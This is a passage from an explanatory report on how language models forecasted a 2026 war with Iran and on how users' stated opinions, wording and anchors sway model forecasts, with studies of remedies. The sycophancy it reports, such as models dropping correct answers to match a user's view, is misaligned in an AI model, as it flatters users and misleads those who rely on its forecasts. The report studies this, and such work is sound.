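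The study's most direct question about the government's survival was whether the conflict could trigger an "internal rebel army." Another, dated March 3, was whether the succession could set off unrest or protests. The paper does not give the outcomes, so each score could correspond to either of two probabilities, depending on whether the event happened.

| Model | Rebel army, if the answer was "no" | Rebel army, if "yes" | Unrest, if "no" | Unrest, if "yes" |
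|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 65% | 35% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 55% | 35% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 78% | 15% | 85% |
| Average | 49% | 51% | 36% | 64% |

On average, the models put the probability of a rebellion at about 50%. Armed separatist groups joined the war against the government, but it is arguable whether a rebellion occurred, because that depends on how a rebel army is defined.

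On unrest, Claude argued that the foreign attack had temporarily suppressed the urge to protest. That reasoning fits a 35% chance of unrest better than a 65% chance. If Claude meant 35%, the researchers counted a "no" as a "yes." The other four models gave between 65% and 85%.

### How the war would end

At each moment, the researchers also asked the models how and when the conflict would most likely be resolved. They summarized each model's main prediction but did not score the answers.

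| Model | First days (February 27–28) | March 6 | Dates implied on March 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Fighting eases in 1–4 weeks; interim framework in 1–3 months | Fighting first eases in 2–4 weeks; then a frozen conflict | March 20 to April 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks | April 17 to May 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks; transfer of power in 1–3 months | Intense fighting for 4–8 weeks; hostilities end in 3–6 months | April 3 to May 1; June 6 to September 6 |
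| Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | Fighting eases and a political transition follows in 2–6 weeks | Fighting eases in 4–8 weeks; then a frozen conflict | April 3 to May 1 |

The short-range forecasts made on March 6 were quite good. The first ceasefire came on April 7, within the window that Gemini, Qwen and Kimi forecast and four days after the end of GPT's window. The framework that Claude forecast came about two weeks late, with the interim deal of June 14.

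Gemini's forecast that hostilities would end by early September was wrong. The June truce soon broke down, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked entering the strait (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

"Frozen conflict" was therefore the best long-range forecast, although the front is less frozen than the phrase suggests. GPT, Qwen and Kimi made this forecast on the seventh day of the war, when Trump was still talking about it lasting four to five weeks. None of them gave a probability or said what would count as a frozen conflict, so the forecast cannot be scored.

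The forecasts also moved later as the war went on. In about a week, the window that Qwen and Kimi forecast for the fighting to ease moved nearly three weeks later. It was mid-March to mid-April at first and April by the end. The early windows were close to what American officials were telling reporters, and the articles from before the attack mentioned plans for operations lasting weeks. The models may at first have been repeating the official schedule.

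### Judgment or caution?

Li and colleagues present the models as resistant to the idea that killing Iran's leaders would end the war. Many of the answers support this description, with arguments that a new leader under attack would need to look strong and that bombing alone was very unlikely to change the regime. American intelligence had reached a similar view before the war, and events have supported it so far.

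But the models' forecasts leaned more toward collapse than toward a quick surrender. In the first days, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi all forecast some kind of political transition within three months. That came true within days if a new supreme leader counts as a transition, but not if it takes a new system of government. On March 6, Kimi wrote that Iran faced "potential civil war," Claude wrote that nobody had clear authority to negotiate, and Gemini wrote that local commanders would make it hard to carry out a central ceasefire order. A month later Iran's government accepted a ceasefire, and in June it signed an agreement.

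The five models' doubts about collapse could also reflect a general reluctance to make extreme forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models both news and market prices, and examined their forecasts for events that happened. Most models gave these events lower probabilities than the market, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so even when traders were nearly certain. Including only events that happened makes any cautious forecaster look underconfident. General caution does not explain the Iran answers very well, since the five models' average confidence was 79%, and they gave 90% or more to retaliation and evacuations. It may explain the even odds on a rebel army.

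One war is too little evidence to judge the models' forecasting, because a forecaster who always expects governments to survive would also have been right about Iran. A better test would be whether a model can forecast a government's fall within days, as happened to Assad's, without already knowing the outcome.

### How models revise a forecast

The Fog of War study shows how forecasts differ from one day to the next, but not how well a model revises its own, because the models answered each question from scratch. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tested this directly by comparing models' revisions with those of human forecasters. It concludes that models treat new information as text to draw on rather than as evidence that should change a probability. Li and colleagues describe the revisions it measured as overly conservative and inconsistent.

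A system that records its forecast as it searches seems to do better. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed two versions of one such system through 408 questions. Forecasts generally improved from the first record to the last, though one version gained little in the final quarter of its research. Forecasts did not always improve as confidence grew. Some useful revisions did not come from news. In one, the system noticed that a contract counted only events after the market's creation, which made some of its evidence irrelevant.

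A search log in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) shows a much bigger jump, on a question about whether American and Iranian diplomats would meet by June 30, 2026. The model was forecasting as of June 11 and started by assuming that relations were at a historic low. Then it found an Al Jazeera article from April 21 in which Trump described a nuclear agreement under negotiation. It labeled the article "CRITICAL NEW EVIDENCE" and set its forecast at 75%. The forecast moved in the right direction, since the two governments reached their interim deal three days after the cutoff. But the article was seven weeks old, and anyone following the war already knew about the talks. The jump was due more to the model's outdated starting point than to anything that had changed in June.

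### Other AI forecasts of the war

Three days before the attack, the *Jerusalem Post* pressed four models to name the date of an American strike. According to OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* (2026), the models refused at first, but some gave speculative dates after repeated prompting. Such a date is weak evidence of a model's forecast, and it has no probability attached.

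Opper, an AI company, had six models debate when the war would end. In *When will the US/Israel war with Iran end?*, dated to about March 25, five voted for "Not in 2026" and one, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, voted for May to August. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a similar debate over news from March 22 to 24, Sonar Pro had voted for "Not in 2026" and criticized Claude Opus 4.6 for expecting a fast American victory like the one in the Gulf War. In both debates, Sonar Pro wrote that it was maintaining its vote.

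With strikes and a blockade continuing in December, the majority looks right. But if the June agreement counted as the end of the war, the majority would be wrong and Sonar Pro's second answer would be correct. The models also read one another's arguments, so their forecasts are not independent.

The clearest public forecast by an AI system came from RAND, a think tank. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that in mid-May RAND's system, which used no classified intelligence, gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The magazine said this was higher than many experts would go. According to Fortune (2026), the system draws partly on the pooled opinions of non-specialists, so its forecast is partly human.

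RAND's 20% forecast that the government would lose power works out to a risk of about 2.9% a month, spread evenly over the 33 weeks that remained. That is between the monthly risks that Polymarket's prices implied in mid-April (2.4%) and early May (3.6%). At a constant monthly risk, RAND's forecast would have fallen to about 2.5% by December 5 because less time remained. If the government is still in power on December 31, the squared error of the original forecast will be 0.04.

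Зеркало.az's *Пезешкиан* (2026), a Russian-language news story from August, reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, believes the United States misjudged Iran's internal politics because it relied on AI assessments and other biased data. He has an obvious interest in saying so. American forces did use AI to choose targets, and they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that those systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory.

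## What happens when the user already has a view

People who ask a language model about a war often have an opinion already, and their wording may reveal it. "Will the government survive the year?" is an open question, while "How soon will the government collapse?" assumes that it will. Another user may write that collapse is certain and then ask for a probability. The government's chances are the same in each case, so if the forecast changes, the cause may be user framing, meaning the opinion, assumption or slant in the question. A model is sycophantic if it tends to move its answer toward what the user appears to believe.

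Researchers can measure how far a user's opinion moves a model's forecast in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a model gives a government a 15% chance of falling when the user offers no opinion, and 30% when the user says it will fall. The log odds rise from −1.735 to −0.847, a shift of 0.89. If 15% was right, the change adds (0.30 − 0.15)², or 0.0225, to the expected Brier score.

Log odds show how much evidence is needed to justify a shift. A shift of 0.89 multiplies the odds by 2.4, which is the right response to evidence that is 2.4 times as likely if the government is going to fall as if it isn't. A move from 1% to 16% is also 15 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about 19.

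### No opinion, a stranger's opinion, the user's opinion

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tested six models on three tasks: predicting how a negotiation or argument would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given country. None of the questions concerned war. Each model gave the probability of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The prompt described the case and some evidence, with no opinion.
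2. The prompt added that a named person believed the outcome would happen.
3. The prompt replaced the named person with "I."

The middle condition separates the effect of an opinion itself from the effect of attributing it to the user. The table gives the average shifts in log odds. The last column shows how the total shift would change a 15% forecast.

| Model | Named person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's | Total | 15% would become |
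|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | +1.16 | 1.16 | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | +0.62 | 0.55 | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 0.40 | 21% |
| Phi-4 | +0.18 | +0.20 | 0.29 | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 0.15 | 17% |

Every model moved its forecast further toward an outcome when the user expected it than when someone else did. But about four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's. If the correct probability was 15%, Claude Haiku 4.5's shift would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.0004, and the smallest Llama's would worsen it by 0.044.

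Atwell and colleagues checked whether each estimate followed by Bayes' rule from the model's other answers. Suppose a model gives a government a 10% chance of falling, and gives a general a 60% chance of defecting if the government is falling and a 20% chance if it isn't. After a defection, the model's estimate that the government will fall should be 25%. An estimate of 35% would be 10 points higher than its other answers imply. The study does not show whether the models became less accurate, because the shifted estimates had no known outcomes to score them against.

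By this measure, the models were typically off by 20 to 45 points before the user gave an opinion. The opinion increased the error in four models, by up to 6 points, and reduced it in two, by up to 3. Atwell and colleagues also report that it increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high and reduced it when the estimate was too low. The increase is largely arithmetic, since any upward push worsens an estimate that is already too high.

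### Certainty, status and "we"

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,600 trivia and science questions. The researchers asked each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, or with an incorrect one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways. On average across topics, the models abandoned a right answer 20% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one, and adopted the right answer 53% of the time when the user corrected a mistake.

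The features of the phrasing that mattered most were how sure the user sounded, who supposedly held the opinion, and whether the wording presented it as shared by the user and the model. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Attributing the opinion to an expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that "we" may change the task. A user who asks what "we" think is arguably asking for the group's opinion, in which case X is the correct answer.

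The user's status had little effect. Accuracy varied by at most 2 points whether users claimed expertise in the subject, claimed it in another subject, or said they had none. Authority over the model and social pressure had similarly small effects, and the stakes of the answer changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Ignoring a user's claim to expertise may be a reasonable rule, since expertise did little to improve the forecasts of Tetlock's specialists. But the models did not apply it consistently, because "an expert in this area said" affected their answers much more than "I am an expert in this area."

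Users' wrong opinions swayed the model most often on hard questions. On geography questions that none of three reference models could answer alone, a user's wrong suggestion led the model to abandon a right answer 43% of the time, compared with 11% on the easiest questions. A question about whether a government will fall has no answer the model could have learned in training, so it probably resembles the hard questions more than the easy ones.

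The user's certainty had a similar effect in other experiments. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that sycophancy rises as the user goes from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. In a small test with one Llama model, Atwell and colleagues found a total shift of 0.48 when the user wrote "I think" and 1.11 when the user wrote "I'm pretty sure." Those shifts would raise a probability of 15% to 22% and 35%, respectively.

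Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added opposite opinions to the same question, at levels of certainty from "maybe" to "certain," and compared how often each of six models took a given position. Their score is a base-10 logarithm, so a score of 1 means a model took the position ten times as often when the user leaned toward it as when the user leaned away from it. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers, its score rose from 0.28 to 1.83 as the user became more certain and phrased the opinion as an instruction. When the user phrased the opinion as a question, the score stayed near zero.

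Not every model gives way to the user's view. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.35 when the user was most certain, meaning that it took a position less than half as often when the user held it as when the user opposed it. An official who discounts a model's answer because she assumes it is flattering her could therefore be correcting in the wrong direction.

### A number, an assumption and the wish to please

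A user's question can distort a forecast in ways that have different causes and need different remedies.

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for factual quantities after showing them a number that supposedly came from a random generator. The number was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. On the anchoring index, 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the two numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had low scores, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.95. If the right answer was 100, Qwen's estimate after the high number would be more than twice its estimate after the low one.

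The stronger models may have ignored the number because they knew the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A user who mentions a commentator's 90% estimate that the government will fall might therefore sway a model more than a user who mentions a wrong height for a mountain.

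A separate problem is that a model's answer may rest on an assumption hidden in the question. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?" If a model replies with tips, its answer assumes that the coworker is difficult. Similarly, "How soon will the government collapse?" assumes that the government will collapse. Suppose the chance of a collapse this year is 15% and, if one comes, there is an even chance that it comes within three months. "About three months" is then a fair answer to the question as worded, but the chance of a collapse within three months is only 7.5%. The *Jerusalem Post* similarly assumed that there would be an American strike on Iran when it pressed four models for the date.

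A model may adopt a user's view out of something like a wish to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested for this with two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). The user suggested a wrong answer to an exam question that the model could otherwise answer. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would. The user's suggestion influenced the models by a similar amount in both cases. Claims from sources that seemed reliable, such as experts and reference works, influenced them much more than the user's did.

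Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give unsupported claims too much weight in general, and that the user's approval explains only a small part of this. This is good evidence against the idea that the models flatter users only when the users will read the answer, but weaker evidence against a general habit of agreeing. Companies train models partly on human ratings, which tend to favor agreement, and a model that learned to agree this way might keep doing so no matter who reads the answer. The user's unsupported claim also influenced the models more than a neutral third party's did, as in Atwell and colleagues' experiment.

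### When the user may know something

A model can reasonably move its forecast toward the user's opinion if that opinion is evidence. How far it should move depends on how much more likely the user would be to express the opinion if it were true than if it were false. For example, suppose a government has a 15% chance of falling, and two hypothetical users both say it is finished. One has campaigned for the war, and would say this 80% of the time if the government were about to fall and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the forecast should rise only to 19%. The other is a diplomat in the capital who would say it 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it weren't, so the forecast should rise to 64%. A model that moves to 30% for both gives the campaigner's opinion too much weight and the diplomat's too little.

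The shift should also be smaller when the model already has the user's evidence. If the diplomat's opinion rests on news reports that the model has read, shifting toward it would count those reports twice, just as extremizing the average of two forecasters who read the same article counts that article twice.

Models do distinguish between sources to some extent. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two everyday options was better for someone. Labeling one option as the current arrangement or the default had little effect on several models when the prompt said the label was random. Advice from an adviser who had studied the person's circumstances moved all of them by more than 5 percentage points. But a user can easily fake a good source. Shapira and colleagues found that a user who reported a lookup tool's result moved most models nearly as much as the tool itself did.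 An official who writes "our intelligence shows that collapse is near" may therefore shift a model's forecast more than one who writes "I think collapse is near," even if both are guessing.

A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But Opus adopted suggestions from a reliable source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. A forecaster like Opus would resist a partisan's suggestions, but it might also have dismissed a well-sourced report that Assad's army was dissolving.

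### Users on opposite sides of a war

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how models answer partisans of a war. The researchers asked ten models about ten contentious issues, including the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and varied the vocabulary, the assumptions in the question and the description of the user. On a five-point scale, switching from one side's preferred terms to the other's moved the answers by 0.74 points on average, and switching the assumptions moved them by 1.14 points. Vocabulary had its largest effect on Gaza, at 1.10 points.

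Describing the user as liberal or conservative also moved the answers toward that user's side. The gap between answers to the two kinds of user was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models. Changing only the vocabulary reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of cases for open-weight models and 4.2% for the others.

These are opinions about policy, not forecasts. A model could adopt a user's view of who deserves to win without changing its estimate of who will win. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) gets a little closer to prediction. It asks models whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then asks the reverse. When both answers are scored on the same scale, their average gives the model's stable position, and half the difference between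 them gives the part that depends on the wording. But the question sets no date and doesn't ask for a probability.

No published experiment appears to have asked models for the probability of an event in a war while varying the user's opinion, or to have compared users who support opposite sides. Khandoga and colleagues asked models for probabilities about Ukrainian towns, but they varied the news that the models read. An experiment that varied the user's opinion would be fairly easy to run, because researchers could measure any shift in the forecasts on the day they asked. They would need outcomes only to find out whether the shift made the forecasts worse.

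### Instructions and opposite questions

The easiest remedy to try is an instruction in the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 ForecastBench questions. The table gives the change in Brier score relative to a plain request for a probability.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score (minus is better) |
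|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select a forecast | +0.033 |

The gains could easily be luck, and only the two large losses were statistically significant. The warning against anchoring had no measurable effect on accuracy, though it moved forecasts slightly closer to 50%, with an average distance of 11.9 points instead of 13.4. But the basic prompt contained no opinion or misleading number, so the trial didn't test whether the warning helps when a user supplies one. The models also date from 2024.

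Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether telling models "Do not be sycophantic" would counter the effect of a user's stated opinion. The instruction reduced the effect in some models and increased it in others, and it helped least when the user was most certain. Their alternative was a series of steps with ten worked examples. The model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, answered from general knowledge, answered while ignoring the user, and then gave its final answer. Claude Opus 4.6's score with the most certain users dropped from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned away from users, leaned away further.

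Bhalla and Gligorić report that their method left the models responsive to real evidence. By contrast, Shapira and colleagues found that simpler instructions against sycophancy reduced the weight models gave to reliable sources almost as much as the weight they gave to users. Bhalla and Gligorić tested their method on yes-or-no answers to debate questions, so its effect on a probability forecast such as 15% is unknown.

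Another remedy is to ask the question and its opposite and check that the answers add up to 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measures the violation as the distance of the sum from 1. A model that gives 40% to a government's fall by June 30 and 75% to its survival past that date has a violation of 0.15. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the inconsistency in money. A forecaster who would pay 50 cents for "yes" and 60 cents for "no" spends $1.10 on a pair of contracts that always pays $1. OpenAI's o1-mini was at least that inconsistent on more than half of the pairs. The two prices in the example add up to 110%, the same average that Friedman found when he put opposite statements to officials.

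Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to make them more consistent with one another, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy, as measured by Brier scores. They note that a model that always answers 50% would pass the consistency check perfectly.

The check can also miss sycophancy. If a user insists that the government is finished, a model might give 30% to its fall and 70% to its survival, when it would otherwise have given 15% and 85%. Both pairs sum to 100%, so to catch the shift, the user or the system has to reverse the opinion as well as the question. If a user who is certain the government will survive shifts the forecast by the same amount in the other direction (0.89 in log odds), it falls from 15% to 6.8%, and averaging the log odds of 30% and 6.8% gives 15% again. But the two shifts may not be equal. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues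 found that one side's framing moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while the opposite framing moved them only 0.23.

### Hiding the opinion

A more thorough remedy is to keep the user's opinion out of the forecasting step. One model rewrites the user's message as a neutral question with a date, and another makes the forecast without seeing the original message. Jhang cites research that distinguishes this from telling a model to ignore what it has read. In one of Jhang's own experiments, models learned how a short everyday story ended, then had to set that aside and estimate how likely the ending had been. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave lower probabilities than they had before learning the ending. They seem to have overcorrected, and a model told to ignore a user's opinion might do the same.

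Hiding the user's opinion prevents it from directly swaying the forecast, but none of the studies discussed here tests whether this improves forecasts of real events. It could make them worse when the user knows something the forecaster doesn't. A system could instead pass on the user's facts without the conclusion, so that the forecaster sees "Two brigades left the capital last night" but not "so it's over." Rewriting the question can also introduce errors, because a model that accepts the assumption in "How soon will the government collapse?" may carry it into the new question. A system could also forecast before and after seeing the opinion, and show the user both numbers.

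### What AI advice does to people's forecasts

A slanted forecast does harm only if people act on it. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. Some people's model was instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters, while others' was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice.

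Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. With one unusual question excluded, the good assistant improved it by 41% and the bad one by 29%. So people benefited even from a badly calibrated assistant, perhaps because they could use its information without adopting its forecast. However, the experiment had only six questions, and removing one changed the results noticeably. The assistants also differed in their forecasting habits, not in whether they agreed with the person.

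People may be better at using a model's answer when it is right than at rejecting it when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 non-forecasting questions on which a model had low confidence. Assistance based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The paper describes this difference as a sign of overreliance, though the wrong answers did not lower people's accuracy.

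An assistant that agrees with the user may do more harm than one that makes random errors. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats the assistant's replies as samples of evidence. If the replies depend on what the user already believes, even a user who reasons well can become more confident without getting closer to the truth. Suppose one official gives an enemy government a 75% chance of falling this year, and a colleague gives it 25%. Each consults an assistant that agrees with them and treats the reply as independent evidence favoring their view by 7 to 3. The first official goes to 87.5% and the second to 12.5%, although neither has learned anything. If the true chance is 50%, their average expected Brier score worsens from 0.31 to 0.39. The average of their two forecasts is still 50%, so a researcher who checked only the group's average forecast would miss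 the harm.
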